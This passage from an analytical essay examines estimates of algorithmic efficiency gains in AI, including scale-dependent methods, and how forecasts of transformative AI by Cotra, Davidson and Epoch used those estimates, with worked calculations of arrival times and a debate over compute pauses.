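Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at one unit of compute and that the new method's line is 1.5 times as steep. To match the new method at 100 units, the old one needs 100^1.5, or 1,000 units, so the saving is tenfold. At 10,000 units, the old method needs a million, and the saving is a hundredfold. If a field moves from 100 units to 10,000 over several years and invents nothing new, the saving relative to the old method still grows by a factor of ten. A formula with a single slope for all years can't represent this growth directly, so the fit attributes it to some mixture of a larger benefit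 from compute and a yearly shift, which looks like steady invention.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of algorithms, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then stop increasing capability once their quality exceeds the amount of compute. The paper presents the evidence against the usual single multiplier as conclusive.

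Anson Ho, the first author of the language-model study, was more cautious when he discussed both criticisms in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also gave considerable weight to scale-dependence and acknowledged that statistical estimates tend to assume that it doesn't exist. The data needed to test for it are hard to find. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* couldn't analyse it because the starting models in its comparisons didn't cover a wide enough range of training compute.

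Ho's main objection to the experiments was the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP per run, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, but in the first version of their paper they extended the results to 10^23. The way savings grow with scale might change over that range. Ho also noted that language models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent innovations.

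The totals have changed a good deal. The first version gave more than 20,000 times at 10^23 FLOP. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 times in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and the later text gives 3,360. They found that the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. The importance of these changes at large scale is therefore better supported than any particular total, though both rely on the extrapolation.

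None of these multipliers applies to ImageNet, but some vision methods also work better at larger scale. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, and surpassed it only with further compute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as a network from 1989, and it performed poorly. Other modern techniques more than halved the 1989 network's error without extra compute or data, so some progress in vision helps at small scale too.

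Scale-dependence might also explain part of the gap between 16 months and nine. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 series tracks networks that match AlexNet's accuracy with less and less compute, and methods that benefit from scale help least when compute is low. Erdil and Besiroglu's sample comes from a field that was using more compute over time. Their formula implies a 37-fold reduction in compute between 2012 and the release of ResNet-50, but the best network in Hernandez and Brown's series at that date had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of only 4.3.

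Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a similar difference for language models, using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute budgets grew, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The resemblance to the two vision figures may be a coincidence. Neither vision study tests this explanation, and the check at ResNet-50's accuracy suggests that any such effect was modest, since the halving time there was still at least a year.

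## How forecasts of transformative AI have used the estimates

Transformative AI is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several forecasts of its arrival compare the effective compute that developers will have each year with a guess at how much a transformative system would need. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy established this method in 2020 with *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors). She based her guesses on biological quantities such as the computing capacity of the human brain. Algorithmic progress is one of three growth rates in such a forecast.

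### The calculation

Tom Davidson, in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), writes the calculation as a product:

effective compute = dollars spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020

The requirement is then the number of FLOP a transformative system would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude.

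Suppose the required training compute is a million times, or six orders of magnitude, that of the largest training run so far. Physical compute (the first two factors together) grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms add 0.40 at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate, so effective compute grows by 0.96 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in 6.3 years. The table gives the wait at four rates of algorithmic progress, both with physical compute growing at this pace and with no further growth in it.

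| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Wait if physical compute grows 3.6 times a year | Wait if physical compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's assumption | 9.0 years | 53 years |
| 1.68 times | Hernandez and Brown | 7.7 years | 27 years |
| 2.53 times | Erdil and Besiroglu | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| 3 times | 2024 estimate for language models | 5.8 years | 13 years |

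While physical compute grows this fast, replacing the 16-month halving time with nine months brings the date forward by less than a year and a half. The compute requirement can matter more, because each order of magnitude adds about a year at the nine-month rate, and nobody knows the requirement to within several orders of magnitude. Davidson's median guess for AI that can do virtually all human cognitive tasks was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, when the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24. Closing that gap would take 17 years at Cotra's rate and 11 at the threefold rate.

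Slower growth in physical compute also lengthens the wait. In Davidson's example, the gap is six orders of magnitude, and the continuous growth rates are 30% a year for spending and 40% each for chips and algorithms. These sum to 110% a year, which gives a wait of 13 years.

### Cotra's and Davidson's lower rates

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and lengthened it to roughly two and a half years. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she writes that she had done "very little research" on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her other source was Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields. Cotra hadn't examined it in detail, but a colleague who knew it put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

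She gave three reasons for lengthening the halving time. First, large groups of researchers could work directly on narrow problems such as ImageNet, which have clear measures of success. Second, nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so any reduction in the compute it required had to come indirectly, for example from methods for image classifiers or language models that happened to carry over. Third, such a model might need vision, language and motor control together, so halving its compute could require progress on several partly separate problems. She set the size of the adjustment by judgment and expected many readers to change it, some in the other direction.

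Cotra's reasons for the adjustment are sensible, but none of them implies a particular number. She roughly halved the rate, from 0.23 to 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. In an online discussion of the 2022 paper, one of its two authors agreed that some reduction was right but found her method "not very principled".

In Davidson's model, the rate of algorithmic progress varies with how much researchers put into improving software and, later, with how much of the research AI can do itself. At first, research inputs grow 18% a year on top of population growth, and each doubling of inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency therefore multiplies by about 1.25 each year, which is close to Cotra's rate. According to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter, Cotra and Davidson both reduced their estimates partly because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on tasks that are harder to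 measure.

### Epoch's use of the nine-month figure

In 2023, Epoch AI used the 2022 estimate in a forecast based on its Direct Approach model. The model uses a scaling law for language models to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. This is roughly the compute a language model would need before a human judge had to read a very long text to tell its work from an expert's. Epoch had scientific papers in mind, because an AI that could write them convincingly would probably be transformative.

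For algorithmic progress, the model starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. It multiplies this by a factor, taken from a poll of Epoch's staff, for how well the rate in vision carries over to potentially transformative models. The factor has a median of about 0.66 and an 80% interval of about 0.36 to 1.24, where values above 1 mean faster progress than in vision. At the medians, the rate is 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, a halving every 13 or 14 months. That halving time is closer to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months than to Erdil and Besiroglu's nine, but the rate is still more than twice Cotra's.

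The model also caps the total gain, because efficiency can't improve exponentially forever. The median cap is about 5.2 orders of magnitude. Progress at the median rate would take nearly 20 years to reach it, so the cap matters mainly for later dates.

Epoch's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with 10% of the probability before 2025 and 10% after 2084. Epoch described the forecast as an extrapolation of trends, not its authors' overall view. The early median depended on assumptions about spending, chips, algorithms and the compute that transformative AI would require. For example, Epoch shifted its estimates of that compute downwards because its method gives something closer to an upper bound.

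The model's appendix doesn't match its main text. It still lists a base rate of algorithmic progress averaging 0.55 orders of magnitude a year with a standard deviation of 0.156, which gives an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75. That range came from an earlier staff poll. According to Epoch's change log, the vision estimate replaced it in July 2023. The appendix also has the old growth rate for spending, which Epoch replaced that October. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix would start with algorithmic progress almost 40% faster than the text describes.

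### The 2026 review of Cotra's forecast

By February 2026, when Alexander published his review, Cotra's original median in the 2050s looked too late to most forecasters. He concluded that much of her reasoning had held up and that the main error was in algorithmic progress. He took his figures from John Crox's 2025 comparison, which used Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch estimated a factor of about three.

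Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet being an easy task, and says progress is faster on the hard tasks at the frontier of AI. But Cotra also lowered the rate she took from Hernandez and Brown, from 0.23 to 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch's threefold estimate is 0.48, so her adjustment accounts for 0.11 of the 0.36 difference, or about 30%. That part of the error has nothing to do with how easy AlexNet's accuracy was to match.

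The ease of the task could explain at most the remaining 0.25, and it probably explains little of that. Even if the threshold table in the 2022 paper is right, moving from 60% to 84% accuracy would raise a rate of 0.23 only to about 0.33. Hernandez and Brown found almost no change in their own check at a harder threshold.

The choice of field is a better candidate, because Cotra used the rate for image recognition, but the systems that came to matter most were language models. Hernandez and Brown's six-month halving time for translation was closer to the later figures for language, but it compared only two systems, so Cotra had some reason to prefer the longer ImageNet series.

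Alexander also says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have made Cotra's forecast very close. Whether that is right depends on how well she predicted physical compute. He writes that she and Davidson were nearly right about spending and chip prices, and that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6-fold figure is hard to reconcile with Davidson's summary of Cotra's inputs, in which spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double about every two and a half years, for combined growth of only 2.3-fold a year. On that summary, Cotra's yearly rate was too low by 0.32 orders of magnitude for physical compute and by 0.36 for algorithms, so the two errors were nearly equal.

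Alexander reports that Epoch's numbers move the date for human-level AI in Davidson's model to 2030. But when Crox recalculated the model with faster growth in compute and algorithms alone, the date for full automation of the economy moved only from 2040 to late 2034. He got to 2030 by also cutting the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, arguing that AI systems of 2024 could already do a small share of AI research.

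The threefold figure has the weaknesses of the statistical method behind it. If Whitfill's rough argument that the method overstates progress ninefold were entirely right, the rate would fall from threefold a year to about 1.13-fold, which is slower than the 1.3 Cotra assumed. Few people who follow the field would guess that low, but the figure being compared with Cotra's assumption is a disputed estimate, not a direct measurement.

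### Current rates for language models

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. It put the halving time at about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. With updated data, the interval is far wider, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper from Epoch AI, gives a sixfold yearly gain from its main method and tenfold and twentyfold gains from two others. The paper describes its results as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The intervals are wide, so even quite different estimates can be consistent.

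The highest recent estimates measure how quickly new models catch up with the abilities of existing ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given capability with less compute than any before them. It estimates that efficiency improved 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. One reader objected that the estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily be more efficient than those, and without the inefficient models the estimate would probably fall to around the level of earlier estimates.

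In early 2026, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all stages of training was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. In the worked example, tenfold progress a year shortens the wait to 3.9 years, while twofold gives 7.0 years and fiftyfold gives 2.7. Ho expected his answer to vary from day to day.

Controlled experiments can give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, the total is a factor of 44, or about 1.9 times a year. The experiment covers only public methods and only pre-training, and its runs were tiny by current standards. Some innovations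 save more compute at larger scale, so the gain at the frontier could be much bigger.

AI companies have better data on their own models but publish little of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and he said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outside studies rely on such estimates. If the estimates overstate the compute behind recent models more than behind older ones, the studies understate algorithmic progress. Kaplan's statement supports a high rate but doesn't give a number that a forecast could use.

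### Forecasting from a single rate

In the online discussion mentioned above, a co-author of the 2022 paper advised against forecasting timelines with point estimates of about one doubling in efficiency per year. The co-author expected progress towards human-level AI to be slower than progress on ImageNet, partly because some ImageNet gains don't carry over to other tasks. Another reason was that researchers can't test an idea directly on a transformative model, whereas on ImageNet they can see the score and try again.

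The later estimates for language models make a slower rate look less likely, though most of them also rely on benchmarks. The advice against point estimates is sound whether the estimated rate is too fast or too slow, because the central figure alone doesn't show the range of possible waits. In the worked example, the limits of the 2022 interval give a wait of 4.1 years for a halving time of four months and 8.6 years for one of 25 months.

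Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic efficiency and the time for compute prices to halve as "static singular values". Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date that was the median forecast in 2026. Epoch's 2023 model used distributions for most inputs, which is one reason its 80% interval spans almost 60 years.

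### Whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute

Readers of the 2022 paper's online summary disagreed about what a halt to larger training runs would achieve. One expected only a short delay and thought that even a permanent ban would at most about double the time to advanced AI. The worked example gives a similar result if algorithms improve threefold a year, with a stop to the growth of physical compute lengthening the wait from 5.8 years to 13. At Cotra's rate, the same stop would lengthen the wait from nine years to more than 50, so the case for a pause seems to depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress.

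The reader who objected accepted such figures for forecasting but not as a causal model, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. The table's last column does not account for this. The final training run uses only a small part of the compute behind a discovery, since many failed experiments come before it. The reader added that an idea may go unused until there is enough compute to show its value, citing forerunners of ResNet from 1989.

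The first reader replied that a ban on large runs wouldn't stop the growth of computing in general. Chips would keep getting cheaper, and researchers mostly find better methods through many small experiments. They extrapolate from those results, so they usually know how a method will perform before trying it in a large run. This answers the objection only to the extent that small experiments are enough, and that extent is disputed. Another participant recalled techniques that had worked much better above a certain scale and pointed out that even modest experiments had grown along with the largest runs.

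Ho gives some evidence for that doubt. He cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho also suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very important for larger models. Researchers limited to small runs might have had the idea without learning that it worked. Davidson (2026) agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such innovations make progress harder without larger runs. He guesses that the effect is small if the rate of progress is taken from companies' internal measurements, which they probably repeat every few months.

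Limiting all research computing would differ from banning only the largest runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, if labour doubles and research compute doesn't grow, progress speeds up by only 46%. The exponents are assumptions. Predicting the effect of a pause would require evidence for them, which neither ImageNet study provides.
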